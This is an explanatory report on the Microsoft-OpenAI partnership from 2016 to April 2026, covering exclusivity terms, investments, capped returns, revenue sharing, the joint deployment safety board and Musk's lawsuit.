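# OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to April 2026: from exclusive partnership to non-exclusive terms

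## What Microsoft and OpenAI supply to each other

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which sells software and rents out computers through its cloud business Azure, have worked together under a series of contracts since 2019. On 27 April 2026 they ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to sell access to its models. They also ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from Microsoft's own sales. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced that day, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030 and a large shareholding, and it remains OpenAI's main cloud supplier.

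### The five parts of the relationship

Computing is the oldest part of the exchange: Microsoft rents OpenAI the computers it uses to build and run its models. In their first contract, in July 2019, Microsoft agreed to build OpenAI a supercomputer and became its only supplier of cloud computing, according to a January 2026 court ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Microsoft is no longer the only supplier, but OpenAI contracted in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, as OpenAI (2025) disclosed when it restructured.

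Training a large language model means adjusting its billions of numbers over and over until it predicts text well. This takes so much arithmetic that developers wire together thousands of specialised chips and run them for weeks or months. The finished model needs more arithmetic for every question a user types, so the bill rises with the number of users. Donations could not cover this. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its largest donors, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, while Microsoft's first investment alone was $1 billion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said the founders concluded in August 2017 that going further would take "a big computer", after an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at a video game, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial described below. A cloud company already had the data centres, electricity and staff, and other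 customers to help pay for them. The need for computing has since grown. According to The Paypers, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expects to spend roughly that much by 2028 on computing for research alone.

In return for money and computing power, Microsoft gets a licence to build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell them to its own customers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that access to the technology was central to his company's willingness to invest. The 2019 licence gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialise one model for one year, and later contracts widened it. OpenAI always kept the right to sell its own technology as well.

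Much of that selling happens through the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models for a fee. A bank's customer-service assistant, for instance, can send each customer's question to a model and show the reply. The bank can buy this access from OpenAI or Microsoft. Until April 2026, the requests ran on Azure either way, as Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI early that year. This rule applied to "stateless" APIs, which keep no context between requests, so each request must include all the context the model needs.

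OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026), so $100 of ChatGPT subscriptions brings Microsoft $20. Until April 2026, Microsoft in turn paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on its cloud, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. Because OpenAI loses money, a share of its profits rather than its sales would so far have paid Microsoft nothing.

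Microsoft also invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three large rounds, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. After the October 2025 restructuring, it held roughly 27% of the company, a stake the two companies valued at about $135 billion. That percentage counts everything that could turn into shares, including employees' holdings. It falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares to others, and it would have been 32.5% without the funding rounds just before the restructuring.

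Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, which is a very large customer of Microsoft's cloud and supplies Microsoft with technology. The two companies also compete, because both sell access to the same models.

### What "exclusive" meant

Microsoft held three separate exclusive rights, each restricting something different. Press reports often describe the whole arrangement as exclusive, but the revenue share and the shareholding never were, and OpenAI has many other investors.

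| Microsoft's right | What OpenAI could not do | What OpenAI could still do | End of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting exclusivity | Rent cloud computing from anyone else | Choose how to use the machines it rented | January 2025 |
| API exclusivity | Run its API on another cloud, or let another cloud resell it | Sell API access itself, on Azure; from October 2025, offer some other products on other clouds | April 2026 |
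| Exclusive licence | License its technology to another outside company to use and sell | Sell the technology itself | April 2026 |

When Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI ended, a weaker right of first refusal replaced it for nine months. OpenAI had to offer its new computing needs to Microsoft before going to a rival. Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025 but kept its other two exclusive rights.

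All of these distinctions applied to the partnership that OpenAI announced with Amazon early in 2026. Amazon's cloud business competes with Azure. OpenAI was by then free to rent computers from other companies, and it was doing so on a large scale through Stargate, its data-centre building programme. But any stateless request that a customer of the Amazon partnership sent to an OpenAI model had to run on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft also collected its usual share of the revenue, because the revenue-sharing arrangement had always covered OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers. In their joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI could therefore describe the licence as exclusive and the Amazon deal as permitted without contradicting their published terms.

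### OpenAI's three legal forms

What Microsoft could own depended on what kind of organisation OpenAI was, and that changed twice.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with donors and no shareholders. Its founders declared that it would not exist for anyone's private gain.

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a capped-profit company under it, OpenAI LP, and moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property there. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit was entitled to whatever was left over. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, and an OpenAI witness said investors would have to receive "north of $250 billion" in total before the nonprofit got its remainder.

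In October 2025, the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has a stated public purpose and can issue ordinary shares. The new company was named OpenAI Group PBC (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake in it. The change removed the cap on Microsoft's returns.

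### How anyone knows the terms

Microsoft and OpenAI have not published most of their contracts in full, so any account of the terms has to combine several kinds of evidence, some more reliable than others.

Joint statements are the most direct source. Both companies agree on the wording, so the statements reliably show what each side accepts. However, they are short, and the companies choose what to leave out. In April 2026, for example, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap", but disclosed neither the percentage nor the cap.

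Microsoft's shares trade publicly, so it must file quarterly reports and audited annual accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). False figures can bring penalties, so these filings are the best source for financial figures. But they mostly contain totals, such as the effect of the OpenAI holding on Microsoft's profits, and few contract clauses. OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It confidentially sent the SEC draft papers for a share sale, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had not disclosed how much money it was making.

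Journalists have reported some details that official sources leave out. For example, the 20% figure appears in Axios' report but not in the official statement. Outsiders cannot check such a number against the contract, so it deserves less confidence than one in a filing, although independent reports from several outlets make it more credible.

The most detailed material on the early years comes from Musk's lawsuit, which forced both companies to hand over internal papers. GeekWire drew on more than 200 documents from the case, including blunt emails between Microsoft executives about whether OpenAI was worth supporting. The January 2026 ruling also summarises the investment terms of 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the judge treated those facts as undisputed unless she noted otherwise. Her remarks about motives need more care, because at that stage of a case a judge must read the evidence in favour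 of the side resisting dismissal, here Musk, and because some of the papers are fragmentary. In one set of meeting notes, for example, she had to presume that Microsoft's executives meant OpenAI when they spoke of "effectively owning" something.

Testimony is an imperfect source because witnesses describe complicated contracts from memory and reporters condense what they hear. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella listed Microsoft's three sources of income from OpenAI as cloud payments, "a profit share" and a return on its investment. The "profit share" is presumably the revenue share, which is based on revenue rather than profit.

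The ruling describes the companies' dealings only up to September 2025. No comparable court record covers the April 2026 agreement, which is known only from company disclosures and press reports.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In 2024, after founding a rival AI company, xAI, he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for the purpose he gave it for, and that they had broken that trust by turning a nonprofit meant to share its technology into a closed, for-profit business. They replied that his gifts came with no such conditions and that he had turned against the for-profit plan only after failing to get control of it.

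Microsoft was a defendant because its investments had paid for the change. In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the claims that Microsoft had interfered with a contract between Musk and OpenAI and had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense. She let the claim that Microsoft had knowingly aided OpenAI's breach of its duties go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she saw "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had actual knowledge of wrongdoing, not just a vague suspicion. She found only that a reasonable jury could side with Musk on this point and did not decide it herself.

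A win for Musk in court could have upset all the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and OpenAI returned to nonprofit status, which would have undone the company in which Microsoft holds shares. He also sought about $150 billion from the two companies for OpenAI's nonprofit, according to *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026), though other outlets put the sum at $134 billion.

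The three-week trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, the day the companies announced their amended agreement. The nine jurors were advisory, so the final decision was the judge's. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported.

Musk had three years to sue, so the case depended on when that period began. He said he recognised the breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. There was evidence that he knew earlier. Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had complained publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". But the January ruling records no evidence that Altman ever told him how high the profit cap was, or that the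 nonprofit had given up substantially all its assets.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced. Nobody has therefore decided whether Musk's donations created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it or whether Microsoft helped. The verdict is not a judgment on Microsoft's conduct, but the documents from the case remain good evidence of what the contracts contained.

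Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. Microsoft welcomed the decision and told Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, that it remained committed to its work with OpenAI. The judge promised a short written ruling. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to press reports in May 2026, the judge had not yet issued the written ruling and Musk had not yet filed the appeal. The judge had already hinted that an appeal would be difficult, because the date Musk's time ran out is a question of fact, which appeals courts seldom reopen.

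## 2016 to 2020: cheap computing, the first billion dollars and the GPT-3 licence

### A discounted customer

Amazon was OpenAI's cloud supplier before Microsoft. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was among the donors OpenAI named at its founding in December 2015, and it sold OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. That contract came up for renewal in September 2016. By then Altman was unhappy with Amazon's terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return, and thought its technology "wasn't that good", according to emails GeekWire found in court files. Microsoft offered a similar discount, and OpenAI switched.

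In November 2016, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft* that OpenAI would make Azure its "primary" cloud platform and run most of its large experiments there. OpenAI could still use other clouds, and soon did.

Microsoft mainly wanted publicity. It was about to launch Azure machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI models. Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (2016) named OpenAI as an early user. An internal slide deck from August 2016 mentioned a "halo effect" for the launch and winning a well-known customer from a rival. According to Quartz (2026), Nadella testified a decade later that Microsoft had cut its prices because it expected promotional benefits.

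OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, or $0.24 an hour for a GPU listed at $1.15, according to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. List prices include a profit margin, so Microsoft's loss was smaller than the discount. Brett Tanzer, an Azure executive, wrote that Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million over three years, which implies that the computing cost about $25 million to provide. But OpenAI was on course to use up its three-year allowance in half that time.

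### Why Microsoft refused to give more

Much of OpenAI's computing went into Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player, and Nadella congratulated Altman. Altman replied by proposing a joint project to play the full five-a-side game. He guessed it would need about $300 million of computing at list prices, only part of which OpenAI could pay.

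Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was willing to treat a modest loss as a marketing expense. But a deal of this size would make sense only if it brought in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently elsewhere, he wrote in an email quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. A few days later he had his team's estimate that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million "over the current contract", which made it "a non-starter". It is unclear whether he meant $150 million in total or on top of the loss already expected. Either way, the figure was ten times the loss Microsoft had projected in 2016. Microsoft's marketing staff also did not want to promote machines beating humans.

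Altman then suggested a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and offered to share OpenAI's technology and intellectual property in exchange for more support. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not cover the extra $35 million to $50 million of computing that OpenAI wanted, and nobody else at Microsoft would either. The deal could have given Microsoft some form of access to OpenAI's technology in 2017 for a small fraction of what it later paid.

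The argument resumed in January 2018. Musk was telling people that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Nadella passed this on to colleagues. He thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than anyone inside Microsoft, but complained that Microsoft was only renting out cheap hardware and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that AGI was near. He wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning that any other supplier's chips would have done as well. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough.

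They hesitated because of Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would go to AWS, criticise Microsoft and then produce "some big new innovation" for a competitor's benefit (Sherwood News, *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work*, 2026). Microsoft still turned the request down, and OpenAI took the Dota 2 project to Google instead. The emails are therefore weak evidence for the claim, sometimes drawn from them, that Microsoft backed OpenAI to keep it away from Amazon.

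### Why Microsoft changed its mind

In March 2018, while OpenAI was pitching plans for a commercial arm, Scott wondered in an email whether its big donors knew about the plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could become a "closed, for profit thing". Musk's lawyers later used the email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Scott testified that he had only been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue such plans, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member. Scott learned over dinner with Altman later that year that Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit company, GeekWire reported from the trial.

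By 2019 Microsoft's main worry was Google. The best evidence is *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange from that June. Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been wrong to dismiss the AI labs' game-playing programs as stunts. The labs had since used the computing systems built for those programs to train language models, and Microsoft could not easily copy the results. His example was BERT, a Google language model. Microsoft already had the design, but it still took about six months to train the larger version, with 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Meanwhile, Google was already using such models in its search engine and moving on to bigger ones. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the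 email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal.

That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. Scott argued that Azure needed a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build, as Google's AI teams did for Google. In 2018 he had objected that OpenAI only wanted Microsoft's chips, but he now saw that demand as part of the attraction, provided that the two companies designed the machines together.

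Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of betting so heavily on another organisation. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, raised a similar doubt in public, pointing out that Microsoft already had one of the most respected private research institutions in the world. Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

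### The July 2019 agreement

The companies announced the agreement on 22 July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP, the new capped-profit company. According to Microsoft (2019), OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and the two companies would jointly build new supercomputers there. OpenAI (2019) said Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider", rather than the "primary" platform it had been in 2016. Microsoft would also be the "preferred partner" for selling OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI.

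"Preferred partner" was a loose term. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. The contract was firmer because it included the one-year exclusive right to one model, a provision neither announcement mentioned.

The announcements omitted other terms. Microsoft had an option to invest another $1 billion. It could also block major decisions, such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, because these needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the capital and Microsoft had contributed 85%, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire cited. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and had a right, so far unused, to a seat on the nonprofit's board.

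OpenAI said it needed a great deal of capital for computing, and that the most obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It chose to license its technology instead. Finding customers, supporting them and building the features they ask for takes staff away from research. Microsoft already had salespeople and customers, so a licence would let OpenAI earn money from its models while Microsoft did the selling. OpenAI soon departed from this plan, releasing its own commercial product, the API, in June 2020.

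### How the investment came back as cloud purchases

OpenAI now had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft, so some of the $1 billion was bound to return to Microsoft as payment for Azure, as Kahn pointed out two days after the announcement. Neither company's announcement gave an amount.

The cash that OpenAI spent on Azure went back to Microsoft, but Microsoft had to supply computers and electricity in exchange. Suppose that OpenAI spent $100 of Microsoft's cash on Azure, and that the service cost Microsoft $60 to provide. Microsoft would then be $60 out of pocket, but would have $100 worth of OpenAI shares and $100 of extra cloud sales. Microsoft had also supplied computing at a loss under the 2016 deal, but had received only publicity and technical feedback in return. This time it received a stake in OpenAI and rights to its technology.

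A week before the announcement, Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's revenue from Azure would far exceed any capped return on the investment. She wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", and so not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Microsoft's return on its first billion was capped at 20 times the investment, compared with 100 times for OpenAI's earliest investors.

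### The supercomputer of 2020

The companies had their first joint supercomputer running within six months of the deal, and Microsoft presented it at its Build developer conference in May 2020. Microsoft described it as a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores, 10,000 GPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server, as quoted in InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model*. The fast connections matter because a large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many chips that must constantly exchange results. If the network is slow, expensive chips sit idle waiting for data.

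OpenAI used the machine to train GPT-3, a language model that writes text in response to text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and about 500 times as many as the version of BERT that Microsoft had struggled to train. OpenAI trained it on nearly half a trillion words. InfoQ gave estimates of $4.6 million to $12 million for the training cost. The highest estimate is little more than 1% of Microsoft's investment.

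The complaint in January 2018 had been that Microsoft was renting out hardware and learning nothing. Now it had designed the machine for one very demanding customer and could apply what it learned to the rest of Azure.

### What Microsoft's "exclusive" GPT-3 licence covered

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, and said in the same post that OpenAI would continue to offer the model through its own API. OpenAI (2020) described a licence for Microsoft's "own products and services" that had "no impact" on developers who used the API, and did not use the word "exclusive".

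The two statements are compatible because using a model through an API is different from having the model itself. API customers could only send requests to GPT-3, which stayed on the Azure machines that OpenAI rented. They could not copy it or run it elsewhere, and they depended on OpenAI for continued access. At the time, new applicants had to join a waiting list. Microsoft, by contrast, could take GPT-3 itself and build it into its own software and cloud services.

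Microsoft's licence was exclusive, so OpenAI could not sell another company, such as Google or Amazon, the same right to build GPT-3 into its own products. OpenAI could still sell API access to as many customers as it liked, and because the API ran on Azure, Microsoft earned hosting fees from those sales too.

The companies did not publish the licence's price or duration. The 2019 contract let Microsoft commercialise one model exclusively for a year. That model may well have been GPT-3, since OpenAI described the licence as part of the 2019 partnership, but neither announcement confirmed this. Some outsiders doubted that exclusivity would be worth much. One reader of the technology forum Hacker News, quoted by InfoQ, expected researchers to reproduce GPT-3's abilities in smaller, cheaper open models within a year.

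### The dispute over openness

Others objected on principle. Musk wrote on Twitter that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open", and commenters joked that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". They could cite OpenAI's own statements. At its founding, OpenAI had said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and when it moved to Azure in 2016 it had promised to share the results with everyone. OpenAI did not release GPT-3 and charged for access to it. It had also withheld the full version of GPT-2 at first, fearing that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text, but released it in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

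Nadella had expressed the same worry about Amazon in 2015. The day after OpenAI launched, he asked colleagues how the lab could be truly "open" if it was tied only to Amazon's cloud.

OpenAI defended itself by saying it needed the money. On its API page it called commercial products "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". In 2019, before the GPT-3 licence, Brockman had told Kahn that licensing some technologies would pay for the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that was "contrary to the mission".

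This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that OpenAI was selling its technology, but it does not explain why only one company could buy a licence, since several licensees would also have brought in money. OpenAI may have had little choice, because it depended on Microsoft for both capital and computing, but it did not say so publicly. The licence disadvantaged Microsoft's competitors but took nothing away from ordinary developers, because OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 only through an API three months before the deal with Microsoft.

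Microsoft's executives noticed the criticism, and at a meeting in October 2020 Nadella said they needed to consider Musk's perspective. Nadella testified that Musk had his phone number but never contacted him to object to the 2019 investment or the GPT-3 licence, GeekWire reported.

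## 2021 to 2023: twelve billion dollars more, and what it bought

In March 2021 Microsoft invested in OpenAI again, and the two companies replaced their 2019 contracts. Quartz reported from the Musk trial that the new investment was $2 billion. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied the contracts while deciding whether the partnership amounted to a merger. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the fullest official account of them and sets out the main terms, but the CMA blacked out many details at the companies' request, including the size of the 2021 investment.

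According to the CMA, the 2019 contracts made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising new technology that came out of the partnership. The 2021 contracts let OpenAI commercialise it too, on terms the CMA withheld. But OpenAI had been selling its API since June 2020. Either the 2019 rule applied only to technology the companies developed together, or the 2021 contracts formally allowed what OpenAI was already doing.

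The $10 billion deal followed in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new contracts were to run for about eight years, until 2030. Microsoft would develop a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI would have to buy their capacity. Microsoft no longer had the right to name a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, which it had never used. It still had a link to the board through Reid Hoffman, who had been a director of both organisations for more than three years, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

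### Nadella's IBM email

Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion investment in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. That month Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it got the operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, and left Microsoft free to sell the software to other computer makers. Buyers soon cared more about running Microsoft's software than about who had made the machine. In 2022 Microsoft was closer to IBM's position, because it owned the hardware while a smaller partner made the part that customers might come to value most.

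Musk's lawyers used the email to argue that Microsoft's motives were commercial. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* went further and concluded that Microsoft invested because Nadella thought it would otherwise become irrelevant, but one email cannot establish that. The comparison with IBM is as much a warning about the terms of a deal as a reason to make one, because IBM's trouble came from the rights it had let its supplier keep.

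Nadella's testimony fits that reading. He said Microsoft was leaving much of the development of its core technology to OpenAI, which created a "massive dependency", according to GeekWire, so he wanted Microsoft to have access to the intellectual property and keep building its own expertise. He called the investment a "one-way door", a decision that is hard to reverse, because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself. Microsoft's own AI teams had to go without some of the scarce computing power given to OpenAI.

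Microsoft took less risk on the hardware than on the technology. FTC staff quote an internal document from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, in which the company noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money. Microsoft had those options whether or not the document was its own, but they would not have made up for the research it had left to OpenAI.

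### What Microsoft received

Over the three rounds, Microsoft obtained OpenAI's know-how, an exclusive licence to its technology, places for Microsoft staff inside OpenAI and a say in major decisions that affected sales. It also had three sources of income: payments for Azure, a share of OpenAI's revenue and a capped return on its investment.

The 2020 licence had covered GPT-3. By 2023 the exclusive licence covered OpenAI's intellectual property in general, with some exceptions, the most important being AGI. Reports of the trial disagree about when Microsoft gained rights to AGI. In *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, Luciano-Adams (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said the 2023 deal extended Microsoft's access to AGI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft gained those rights only in the 2025 restructuring. The later date is almost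 certainly right, because the CMA had the contracts and still listed AGI as an exception in March 2025.

With a copy of GPT-4, Microsoft could run the model in its products. To build a better one, it also needed OpenAI's know-how about preparing the data, arranging the training and fixing problems. Nadella was confident that Microsoft had enough. In an interview quoted by FTC staff, he said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

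Employees passed on some of this knowledge. Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and would later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees, according to Piedmont Exedra. Luciano-Adams describes the 20 as engineers and says the figure applied to the first three years. One company in the FTC study, left unnamed by the staff, called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

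Microsoft's say in "major decisions" covered those affecting how OpenAI commercialised its technology. The CMA found two examples from the first half of 2023. In the first, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's ordinary API instead. In the second, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal. The CMA blacked out most of what passed between the companies in both cases. The published evidence suggests that OpenAI felt it had to ask Microsoft, but does not prove that Microsoft blocked the first collaboration.

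Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said in recorded testimony reported by Quartz that the company's total revenue from the OpenAI relationship was about $9.5 billion. That figure is before costs, and some of the cash OpenAI spent with Microsoft had originally come from Microsoft.

### The capped return

OpenAI was still a capped-profit company, so its contracts limited what each investor could earn. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Brad Smith, the company's president, put Microsoft's limit at $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times its money.

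FTC staff describe the $92 billion as a cap on the profit that OpenAI would allocate to Microsoft. It was not a forecast that Microsoft would receive the money. The contracts called it a "target redemption amount", and reports of the trial describe it as a projection or, in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), as a target. When Molo wrote the number down in court, Nadella told him to write "zero" or "negative" as well.

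Microsoft's return on its first $1 billion had been capped at $20 billion. If that cap still applied in 2023, the remaining $12 billion could have earned up to $72 billion, or six times the investment.

From 2025, the maximum payout was to rise by 20% a year, plus an adjustment for inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Without inflation, and if OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime, the maximum after *n* increases would be $92 billion × 1.2ⁿ.

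| Yearly increases | Microsoft's ceiling | Multiple of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $92.0 billion | 7.1 |
| 1 | $110.4 billion | 8.5 |
| 2 | $132.5 billion | 10.2 |
| 3 | $159.0 billion | 12.2 |
| 4 | $190.8 billion | 14.7 |

A sum growing at 20% a year doubles in about 3.8 years, so Molo could say that the $92 billion would more than double in less than four years.

The increases would have made the cap very hard to reach. The first would have added $18.4 billion, more than five times OpenAI's 2024 revenue, which the CMA put at about $3.5 billion. Unless OpenAI's profits grew enormously, or it paid its investors from a stock-market listing or similar event, Microsoft's cap would have risen faster than OpenAI could make payments toward it.

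This mattered to the nonprofit because it was entitled to whatever remained once the investors had received their maximum. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion before anything remained. The nonprofit's own allotment within that sum was only $6.08 billion, or 2.2%, while Microsoft's was 15 times as large. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been worth 15 times the nonprofit's, and pointed out that the yearly increases would also reduce the remainder.

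The nonprofit's multiple was far higher than Microsoft's. Its $6.08 billion was 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed. Schizer's objection is therefore strongest as a complaint about the valuation, which was so low that a generous multiple could not make up for it. Nadella answered that Microsoft had taken risks nobody else would and had spent heavily on computing beyond the $13 billion.

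The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap, so at most one of the yearly increases can have taken effect.

### Revenue sharing in both directions

The revenue share was separate from the capped return. The CMA confirmed that each company paid the other a share of what it earned from OpenAI's technology, but published no percentages. The 20% figure for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft comes from press reports. The regulators' reports don't give the rate Microsoft paid OpenAI.

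Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 on OpenAI's API. At the reported rate, OpenAI owes Microsoft $200 of that. From the remaining $800, OpenAI must also pay for the Azure computers that handled the firm's requests, so Microsoft is paid twice on the same sale.

Now suppose the firm buys the same access from Microsoft. Microsoft collects the $1,000, runs the model on its own machines and owes OpenAI a share. If that share were also 20%, an assumption made only for this example, OpenAI would receive $200 and pay nothing for computing. On those figures, OpenAI would earn more by selling directly if its computing costs were less than $600.

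The two companies were competing for this customer, and the payments gave each a share of the sales it lost to the other. Each still had reason to want the sale itself. Microsoft stood to keep the larger part of an Azure sale, along with the customer's other cloud business, while OpenAI kept its direct relationship with anyone who bought from it.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

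Because they sold the same models, the two companies also needed a way to decide when a model was safe to release, and in 2021 they set up a process for this under a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described the process in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their teams then documented for the board the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. This work could include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and tests by outsiders. The board reviewed GPT-4 this way. Microsoft then did its own review of each product, because filters and other safeguards can be added at that stage.

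Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft had released a test version of GPT-4 in India before the model's launch and without the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Journal's Keach Hagey, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the release. It also says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

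Both articles draw on the Journal's reporting, which relied on insiders, so they do not independently confirm each other. Testimony at the Musk trial supports part of the story but makes the details less clear. The Next Web reported that Tasha McCauley, another former director, described Altman falsely claiming that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India without a safety review. GPT-4 Turbo was a later model, announced in November 2023, so the article may have combined two incidents.

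If the India test happened as Hagey describes, the joint board could not stop Microsoft from testing an unreleased model on the public. OpenAI's directors, who were responsible for the nonprofit's mission, could not object either, because they did not know about the test.

### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors at the start of November 2023. On 17 November four of them dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. The four had come to distrust Altman, and one of them, Sutskever, had written a report accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". The CMA concluded that the decision was unrelated to the Microsoft partnership. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote and received less than an hour's notice.

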